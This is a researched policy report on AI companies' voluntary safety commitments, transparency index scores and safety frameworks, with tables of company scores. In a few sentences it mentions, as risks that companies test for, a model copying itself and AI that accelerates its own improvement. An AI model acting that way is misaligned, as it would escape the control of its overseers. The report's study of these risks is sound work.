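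7. give priority to research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, and support public education about AI.

The sixth promise is much more specific than anything in the 2022 statement. For each significant new model covered by the pledge, a company would report its safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The company could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. In the red-teaming commitment, the companies also promised to disclose their safety procedures in these reports. On competence, they agreed to support training for students and workers and to help citizens understand what AI is, what it can do and where it fails.

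The July promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company therefore did not have to report on its next model if it was less powerful than GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the rule to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House expected to follow up with binding rules, and *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges "an important bridge to government action". President Biden issued an executive order on AI in autumn 2023, but the next administration rescinded it. Nobody formally withdrew the pledges, but there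 was no system for monitoring them.

### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the White House text. A company scored one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise.

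Wang and colleagues counted only information that the company had deliberately published and that they had gathered by December 31, 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They searched by hand through research papers, model cards, policies and blog posts, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything they had missed. Two of them independently scored every case, and the whole team settled disagreements.

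The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 cases, or 76%. They would have agreed on about 50% by chance, because each case had only two possible scores and the companies earned about half the points. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments. For example, it is hard to decide whether a company has done enough to "protect children".

In the version published in the conference proceedings in October 2025, OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3% in the results section and 54% in the abstract. An earlier version of the paper gave 52%.

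The longer version of the paper, which includes every individual score, gives these averages for the eight commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 1 |
| Public reports on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
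| Society's greatest challenges and public education | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 10 |

The abstract of the proceedings version gives a lower average for the security of weights, 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The average is higher in the longer version because Wang and colleagues gave Palantir full marks by default, as it did not develop frontier models as far as they knew. Moving one of 16 companies from zero to 100% raises the average by about six points, which accounts for the gap. The lower figure is the better guide to what companies disclosed, since Palantir's marks do not reflect any disclosure.

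Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because membership itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, awarded for sharing information. Those two points explain less than seven percentage points of the gap, so most of it has another cause.

### Broken promises and unreported ones

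A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it and published nothing, and the score would be the same. Suppose that a company keeps a share k of its promises and publishes proof for a share d of the ones it keeps. If it gets no undeserved points, its score is

k × d.

An average score of 17% on the security of weights is not enough to tell how many of their promises companies kept. They could have kept 17% and proved every one, or kept 68% and proved a quarter of those.

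Wang and colleagues concede that, apart from the commitment on public reports, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they had done. But they argue that the companies made the pledges in public, had spoken in favour of transparency, and had agreed to the pledges partly to earn the public's trust. They also argue that relying on companies' own documents is fair because each company can raise its score by publishing more.

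This is a good reason to criticise companies for their silence, but it does not make their silence evidence of a broken promise. How much we can learn from a score of zero depends on how likely a company is to publish proof that it kept a commitment, which varies a great deal between commitments.

For the security of weights, d is probably low. A company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves, and Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could undermine security. Still, Anthropic mentioned a programme to detect insider threats, and OpenAI described a system that controls which employees can reach sensitive material, including weights. Neither disclosure would help a thief much. The companies that published nothing could probably have made similar disclosures, but their silence is weak evidence that they left their weights unprotected.

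Companies have reason to publicise rewards for reporting flaws, however, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Even Anthropic's programme, open only to invited researchers, was public knowledge. Here d should be close to one, so the average of 34% probably means that many companies had no such scheme for their AI models.

The companies had promised to report publicly, so failing to publish was itself a breach of the pledge. All 16 companies described what their models could do, and 15 listed forbidden uses. Only seven reported adequately on risks to society, and only five each on safety evaluations and adversarial testing results. Companies published information that helps to sell a model or limits their legal liability much more readily than the test results outsiders need to judge whether it is safe.

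Some of these zeros are debatable. Nvidia published safety results but lost the point for safety evaluations because it reported none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Amazon described its red-teaming but not the results. Palantir may not have released any model that the pledge covered. Even so, the low scores for safety evaluations and adversarial testing are stronger evidence of broken promises than the more widely quoted figure for the security of weights.

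Companies did worst at improving the public's competence, and none earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no credit for it because the fund's description covered only the capabilities of AI and left out its nature, limitations and impact. That judgment was harsh, given how vague the pledge was. Half the companies did earn the point for training students and workers.

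### Points that companies may not have deserved

The method can also be too generous. Every company earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. Eight companies made no models that generate sound or images, so each automatically received all four points for marking such content, 32 in total. Without those 32 points and Palantir's three for security, the companies earned 221 of the remaining 445, and the average falls from 53% to about 50%.

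Relying on companies' own documents creates a more serious problem, since a company can make a practice sound better than it is. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models, although the pledge covered them. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for its programme, citing an OpenAI document from 2023. According to Stein-Perlman, the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta met the wording of the promise but excluded important problems, such as ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

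The quality of testing is even harder to score from published documents, because a company can red-team a model badly and still document that it red-teamed the model. Transformer also recounts a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports, which protected companies from unproven accusations but also ruled out most evidence of how well they tested their models.

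### What the companies said they had done

Eight of the 16 companies published some account of their progress. Wang and colleagues found several claims unconvincing. Meta counted its public documents on models as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but got no points because it had not shown that the internal exercises covered the promised risks, or that the external ones were organised and detailed enough.

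These rulings may be unfair to a company that did good work and described it briefly, but they follow from the study's purpose. A count of red-teaming exercises does not show their results or exactly what the testers were looking for, and Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that outsiders did not know either.

Journalists learned somewhat more by asking the companies directly. For the first anniversary in July 2024, MIT Technology Review questioned the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* summarises the result as welcome progress with large caveats. Companies were doing more red-teaming and more to mark AI-generated content, but it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed. When Transformer asked Meta why it did not seem to test whether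 its models could copy themselves, a risk named in the pledge, a spokesperson confirmed that the company ran no specific test for this and instead tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which it considered a possible forerunner. A search of public documents could not have confirmed that Meta ran no such test.

Wang and colleagues held up Anthropic's account as the model for others. This web page lists the company's voluntary commitments and describes its practices. The November 2024 version lists the White House pledge fourth among eight sets of commitments. But the pledge does not appear in the notes that match each practice to particular commitments, so readers had to work out for themselves which practice was meant to fulfill which promise.

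A few months later the pledge disappeared from the page. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed the deletion. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still followed the commitments, that nothing had changed in substance and that it was working on a fix, according to People of Color in Tech (2025). Clark may well have been right about the company's conduct, but the public had depended on the company's own website for a record of its voluntary promise, and on a watchdog to notice when that record changed.

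In the July 2026 version, Anthropic describes work that bears on several of the original promises, including system cards for each new family of models, rewards for finding flaws, and risk reports every three to six months. It also describes a free course on working with AI and a partnership to bring AI tools and training to more than 100,000 teachers in 63 countries. Wang and colleagues had given Anthropic no points for education in 2024, because its courses then taught people to use Claude and were not aimed at students, workers or the wider public. The company now appears to be doing much more, though it might have done so without the pledge.

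### Whether the pledges changed anything

The scores cannot show whether signing changed any company's behavior, because Wang and colleagues had neither scores from before the pledge nor a comparison with similar companies that did not sign. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

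Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did to keep each promise and which of those actions they would not otherwise have taken. Companies might exaggerate the second point, but they would have to make specific claims that others could challenge. Wang and colleagues also want each promise to define success and fit the company's business. It made little sense to ask companies that mostly do not develop models to guard model weights. The White House did better in 2024 with pledges against sexual abuse through AI-generated images, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties suited to the platforms they run.

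Defenders of voluntary pledges told Transformer that they are quicker and more flexible than legislation, and that they let lawmakers see possible policies in action before legislating. The White House pledges gave outsiders a list of promises to check. Governments soon sought more pledges, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. But Chris Painter of METR doubted that voluntary testing could be enough indefinitely, and expected the industry to eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

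## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and several other universities have scored leading developers on 100 points of disclosure in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They write the questions themselves, whereas Wang and colleagues had to turn vaguely worded promises into yes-or-no questions. One of the index's researchers, Percy Liang, had asked for more detailed norms after the joint statement of 2022. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses, so the index covers an image generator as well as language models.

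*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score fell to 40.69 out of 100, after rising from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. About two thirds of the fall came from scoring a different set of companies. The rest is hard to interpret because the researchers also rewrote most of the questions. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a separate annual review, repeats its scores. The models covered in the December edition, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, have since been replaced by newer ones.

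### How the researchers score a company

Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern the inputs to a model, such as training data, computing power and cost. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and how the company released it. The other 36 concern its use, from the rules for users to the effects on society. The researchers score each company on one flagship model.

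The source of the evidence has changed with every edition. In 2023 the researchers themselves searched ten developers' public documents. In 2024 they asked 19 developers to write reports answering all 100 questions, and scored only the 14 that agreed (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, 2024). In 2025 they contacted 23 companies. Only seven wrote reports, the researchers wrote reports for six more from public documents, and the other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, were not scored. One company that declined said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

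Two researchers score every answer independently and then resolve any disagreements. In 2025 they initially agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, compared with 76% agreement on scores for the White House pledges, so fixing the standard of proof in advance seems to have helped. Each company then sees its draft scores and can contest them, clarify an answer or disclose something new. Companies revised an average of 18.9 answers each, which raised the average score by 9.7 points from about 31.

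For the six reports that they wrote themselves, the researchers also had an AI agent search for evidence. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, which took expertise to weed out. Since the researchers overlooked this much in 2025, they probably also overlooked a good deal in 2023, when they had no such help, so the first scores may be somewhat too low. Companies had published the information that the researchers missed, but few ordinary readers would have found it.

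### What earns a point

The *IBM Transparency Report* and the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, both from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), print each company's answers beside the scoring rules. Three indicators illustrate the scoring standard.

| Indicator | What the company must disclose | IBM | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web crawling | The name of its crawler, the program that collects web pages, and how website owners can opt out | Passed: IBMCrawlerBot, which obeys the opt-out file on each site | Passed: GPTBot, which owners can exclude with the same file or by blocking its addresses |
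| Size of training data | The amount, in suitable units and by type of data | Passed: 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | Failed: not disclosed |
| Computing used in the final training run | The number of operations and how the company measured it | Passed: 5.66 × 10²³ | Failed: not disclosed |

IBM explained that it had multiplied 832,102 hours of processor time by a measured rate of 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per hour. Readers can check the multiplication but have to trust IBM's figure for the hours.

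Vague answers do not earn points on the index. OpenAI wrote that it had trained o3 on "diverse datasets", including public information, material from partners and data from users and human trainers, but the scorers ruled that this left its exact methods unclear. IBM listed four methods and earned the point.

A company can also earn points without revealing much. IBM passed three questions about new human-made training data by answering that it had acquired none. It passed another, on what it pays for licensed data, partly by stating that its contract with one supplier forbade disclosure. These rules are reasonable, since "none" is an informative answer, but they make it easier for companies with simpler methods to score well. The scorers also accepted some answers about an earlier model. They list IBM's flagship as Granite 3.3, but the computing figure and risk test results IBM gave are for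 Granite 3.0 8B.

### The 2025 scores

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report | Main customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company | Businesses |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company | Businesses |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company | Businesses |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Researchers | Both |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company | Both |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company | Businesses |
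| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company | Both |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Researchers | Both |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company | Consumers |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Researchers | Both |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Researchers | Both |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | Researchers | Consumers |
| xAI | – | 14 | Researchers | Both |

One passage of the paper gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the scores in this table fit the published average.

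Wan and colleagues divide the companies into three groups. The top three average 78, the next seven 36 and the last three 15. IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and last and second to last in 2025.

Mistral's score fell partly because in 2024 the researchers assessed a model whose weights anyone could download, and in 2025 one that Mistral kept on its own computers. Mistral's points for inputs fell from 15 to zero. Meta lost points in all three domains, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

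### What companies keep to themselves

Companies disclosed least about the make-up of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing and 29% for the models' impact. They earned 69% for rules on acceptable use and for information about the release, and all 13 published terms of use. As with the White House pledges, they were most willing to publish what customers need or what limits their own liability.

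Usage figures matter for safety because outsiders need both a model's failure rate and its number of conversations to judge the harm. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, that means ten cases a day at a million daily conversations and 10,000 a day at a billion. No company gave detailed figures for how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic disclosed the most about usage, with studies of what people use Claude for, one of them based on a million conversations.

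Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies see their computing power as a competitive advantage. Anthropic itself gave the same explanation for 27 indicators, that the information was proprietary. Google argued more specifically that the amount of computing, the number of parameters and a summary of the data could together help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models. That is a fair argument against publishing all three, but it does not explain why a company would withhold, say, the amount of water used in training. For environmental figures, Google cited the lack of a standard method.

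IBM's full marks for inputs show that a company can disclose this information, but IBM probably had fewer valuable secrets to lose than a frontier developer would. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, whereas a leading system costs hundreds of millions to train. According to Wan and colleagues, developers were most secretive about the models that outside estimates suggest used the most computing power.

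Companies had become more open about one subject, how they protect model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues had found that 11 of the 16 companies in the White House pledge published nothing about it. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the index published something, some of them for the first time and in response to the index. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, though both had cited security as a reason not to disclose other information. Some of the companies that had published nothing may therefore have already had protections, while others may have added them during the year.

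### Evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat

Nearly every company publishes test results, but few publish enough for anyone else to check them.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
| --- | --- |
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |
| Results of tests for risks, published with the model | 4 |
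| Code and prompts to repeat the tests for risks | 1 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the tests of safeguards | 0 |

The code and prompts matter because small details of a test, such as the wording of a question, can change the result considerably. Without the code and prompts, an outsider who gets a different score from the company's cannot tell whether the company made an error or ran a slightly different test.

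Overlap between training data and test questions is a separate problem, because a model may have memorised the answers. Suppose that a share c of the questions appeared in the training data, that the model remembers all of those answers, and that it gets a share a of the other questions right. Its reported score is then

s = c + (1 − c)a, so a = (s − c)/(1 − c).

A reported score of 80% reflects a true ability of 80% if none of the test questions were in the model's training data, 75% if a fifth of them were, and 60% if half were. Readers cannot correct the score because no company adequately discloses what share of the questions was in the training data. Similarly, a model trained on the questions in a safety test could look safer than it is.

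Even when test material would not help an attacker, developers have a good reason to withhold it. Published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. But developers could still give the questions to an outside tester in confidence. Only five companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.

### The fall from 58 to 41

The average score fell by 17.2 points between 2024 and 2025, but the two averages cover different sets of companies. The published scores make it possible to break down the drop.

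| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| Five scored only in 2024 | 62.6 | – |
| Four scored only in 2025 | – | 21.5 |
| All | 57.9 | 40.7 |

The nine companies in both editions fell by 6.1 points. The five that left had lifted the 2024 average by 2.6 points, from 55.3 to 57.9, and the four that joined pulled the 2025 average down by 8.5, from 49.2 to 40.7. Added together, these three effects make up the whole fall:

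6.1 + 2.6 + 8.5 = 17.2.

Part of the newcomers' effect comes from a change in the rules. In 2024, the researchers asked xAI for a report and left it out when it did not supply one. In 2025 they scored it anyway, and it got 14, though it may have been just as secretive the year before. The 2025 average therefore includes some companies that did not volunteer, while the 2024 average covers only those that did.

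Of the nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the others all lost points. The median, which is much less sensitive to a few extreme scores than the average, fell from 55 to 41. However, Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, account for 42 points of the nine's net loss of 55. The seven that wrote their own reports both times fell by less than two points on average, from 56.0 to 54.1, with gains at IBM and Writer offsetting most of the losses at the other five.

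Writing a report helps a company because it knows where its documents are, can answer each question directly, and can add facts it had never published. Bommasani and colleagues found that in 2024 companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without those disclosures the average would have been about 44, so they account for roughly two thirds of the rise since 2023. AI21 Labs, for example, published its first model card for the model under review.

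These gains gave the public new information, but they depended on companies' willingness to take part. The share that agreed to write a report dropped from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In the 2025 edition, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. The gap may arise because companies that take part are more open than the rest. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators for things that are public by nature, such as downloadable weights or a log of changes, which the researchers could find without help. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. Those that took part do seem more open, but the difference is much smaller than in the overall scores.

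The two years' scores would not be comparable even if the companies and methods matched, because the indicators changed. Nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. Many became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. Some became easier, since a company now has to name only its five largest sources of data and can earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information. Nobody rescored the 2024 reports under the new rules, so there is no way to tell how much of the 6.1-point drop came from the changes to the indicators.

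The best evidence that transparency really declined comes from companies that answered the same question less fully than before. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure a year later. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing. Meta had disclosed the type and number of its processors, but later gave only their type and total hours of use. OpenAI also made the change most relevant to safety. Its system card for GPT-4 described how automated systems and human reviewers detected misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned users who kept breaking the rules. OpenAI disclosed far less about enforcement in its card for o3.

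The six companies in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. The average was higher in 2025 than in 2023 despite harder questions, which may mean the companies had become more open. But some of the increase could come from a change in method, because five of the six wrote their own reports in 2025, whereas in 2023 their documents were searched.

### Business customers and the Frontier Model Forum

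Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 in 2025, those that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses demand more information because they take on some of the risks of the models they build on. IBM uses its score as a selling point in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, which advertises a lead of 23 points over the next-best model.

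All four business-focused companies also wrote their own reports, which raises scores, but this does not explain the gap, because Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote theirs too and averaged only 36. Some of the gap may come from the scoring rules. No company gave detailed figures for the amount of usage, yet Writer earned full marks for usage data, probably because it explained that its customers hold the information. Four companies are also a very small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39, below Google. One company that refused to take part in 2025 argued that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for firms that sell to businesses. Customers' demands probably encourage disclosure, but a company can also meet them by disclosing information privately.

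Averages for other groups are just as sensitive to a single company's score. For instance, signatories of the EU's code of practice for AI scored 11 points higher on average than the other companies, but only four points higher when IBM is excluded.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain nothing from a high one. They know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, whereas two companies with their totals would match on about 51 by chance. But Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70, so it reached a similar total by disclosing different things. Companies with similar businesses and similar lawyers could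 produce this pattern without a common strategy.

Forum members had done much better than other companies on the White House pledges, but they averaged 38 on the index, slightly below the others' 42. The pledges were mostly about safety practices and policies, and large companies have staff to write documents about these. The index also has 34 questions about inputs, on which forum members did considerably worse than the other companies.

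### Whether the index rewards paperwork

EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly, criticised the first edition for measuring how well a company documents a commercial product. It predicted a "pay-to-win game" in which large companies would hire staff to write a paragraph for every item on the checklist. It also complained that releasing a model's weights and training data, which lets researchers test claims themselves, earned only three points. GPT-4 had scored 48, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. The critics had a stake in the result because they, or organisations they belonged to, had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the scored models. They calculated that it deserved 85%. But they gave specific examples, including details that the scorers had marked as missing but that appeared in the project's own papers.

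Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that they had set a low bar and that companies could treat the index as a game. The 2025 rules partly address these problems. Vague statements now earn less, as OpenAI's answer on training data shows, and a company must release the code and prompts to earn a point for a repeatable test. But Wan and colleagues report that almost every answer from IBM follows the format of the sample answers they had sent out. This is probably partly helpful standardisation and partly skilful form-filling, though IBM did supply actual numbers.

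The complaint about weights still has merit. Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download their flagship models and scored 26 and 32, while Anthropic, which did not release its weights, scored 46. A researcher testing a model for hidden faults would usually learn more from the weights than from policy documents, but anyone who wants to know whether the company tested for those faults, or how to report one, needs the documents.

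EleutherAI also argued that writing about possible harms does not make a company transparent, any more than handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries makes a gun maker transparent. This is right about generic lists of dangers. But test results for a particular model are closer to a pamphlet that says how often one particular gun misfires, which would be very useful.

### What the score can show about safety

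A company earns a point for publishing a test result whether the result is good or bad. IBM reported scores for its model in seven categories of harm, from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. It would have earned the same point with much lower scores. The researchers also do not check whether a company's statements are true. The total score therefore cannot show that one model is safer than another, and a careful company that publishes little will score badly.

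The total score also gives little weight to safety. The 22 indicators that deal most directly with safety fall into four groups, which cover risks, safeguards built into the model, safeguards added when people use it, and monitoring after release. Counting only the points for these indicators changes the ranking.

| Company | Risks, safeguards and monitoring (out of 22) | All indicators (out of 100) |
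| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 21 | 95 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 35 |
| AI21 Labs | 16 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 16 | 46 |
| Writer | 15 | 72 |
| Amazon | 14 | 39 |
| Google | 11 | 41 |
| Mistral | 8 | 18 |
| Meta | 7 | 31 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 32 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 26 |
| Midjourney | 2 | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | 14 |

OpenAI trails Writer by 37 points overall but leads it by two on safety, where it earned almost half its total. Most of the overall gap comes from disclosure of information about data, computing, cost and usage. Some of this information bears on safety indirectly, but the overall ranking is a poor guide to OpenAI's openness about safety. Small differences in the safety ranking mean little, since a single debatable answer can reverse them.

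xAI earned no points on the index for disclosing Grok 3's risks, its safeguards or any monitoring after release. It may have done careful work on all three in private, but a company considering building a product on Grok 3 had no public evidence of it and would have had to ask xAI, run its own tests or choose another model.

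## Company safety frameworks and the grades outsiders gave them

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which are their standing policies on dangerous model abilities. Outsiders who graded these documents found most of them vague. Between 2024 and 2026, several leading companies weakened their promises to stop work on a model they could not make safe. The companies publish each new version, so outsiders could see these changes but could not prevent them.

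### Inside OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. That version was still current in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research so much that AI improves itself. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High for weapons if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making one with laboratory equipment and no human help. The Critical threshold for self-improvement is more precise, requiring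 a model to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and to keep this up for several months.

OpenAI's procedure has four steps:

1. Staff test the model, try to bring out its full abilities and report the results.
2. If the model reaches High, OpenAI must reduce the risk sufficiently before deploying it, for example by monitoring use or restricting access to trusted users. At Critical, it needs safeguards during development too, and must halt development if it lacks them.
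3. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the planned safeguards, and makes a recommendation.
4. The company's leaders decide, with or without the group's advice. A committee of the board can review their decision, and the board can reverse it.

The procedure is clear, but the thresholds are hard to apply. OpenAI does not define "meaningful" help, and the Future of Life Institute found no clear link between most of the thresholds and particular tests. The most direct way to measure how much a model helps novices is an experiment comparing novices who use it with novices who don't. According to the institute, none of the nine companies it graded had run such an experiment on its flagship model. When OpenAI judges a model to be below High in its system card, readers cannot work out what result would have changed that judgment.

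### From Seoul to twelve frameworks

The evaluation organisation METR proposed company safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI followed before the end of the year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them.

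METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The Seoul commitments probably prompted several of these, though at least two of the twelve are older than the commitments. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025. Six companies that had made the commitments, including Mistral and Inflection, had still published no framework by early 2026.

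METR also counted how many frameworks include each of nine common elements. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Nine define thresholds for dangerous abilities, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. These figures are a poor measure of quality, since a vague sentence on a subject counts as much as a detailed plan.

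### What the frameworks leave out

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, examined the same twelve companies' frameworks much more closely. It scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the first three dimensions below, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results.

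| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | Which dangers exist and how they could cause harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and the thresholds that follow | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treatment | Safeguards and continued monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
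| Governance | Who decides, who checks and what the company reports | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, so it does not reflect the major revision of February 2026.

On some criteria, almost every company fell short. None of the twelve scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of danger it had not already listed, or for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as the maximum share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed. None defined acceptable risk by combining a probability with an amount of harm, as in "less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage". All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. That promise would be easy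 to make, and without it readers cannot tell whether a published outside review is complete.

The final column of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision for every criterion. The four dimensions count equally, so such a company would score 54% overall, three times the median. In governance, where the gap is widest, companies could adopt practices their competitors have already put in writing. Analysis is harder to improve. Airlines can estimate the chance of an engine failure from decades of flights, but nobody has comparable records for a model that helps to design a weapon. Some of the low scores therefore reflect gaps in the science, though a company could still say how much risk it would accept.

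### The grades of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded companies on their conduct as well as their frameworks. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators grouped into six domains. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, though not all of them graded every domain. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so each reviewer decided how to weigh them and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six results into an overall score on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0.

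| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Information Sharing | Safety Frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

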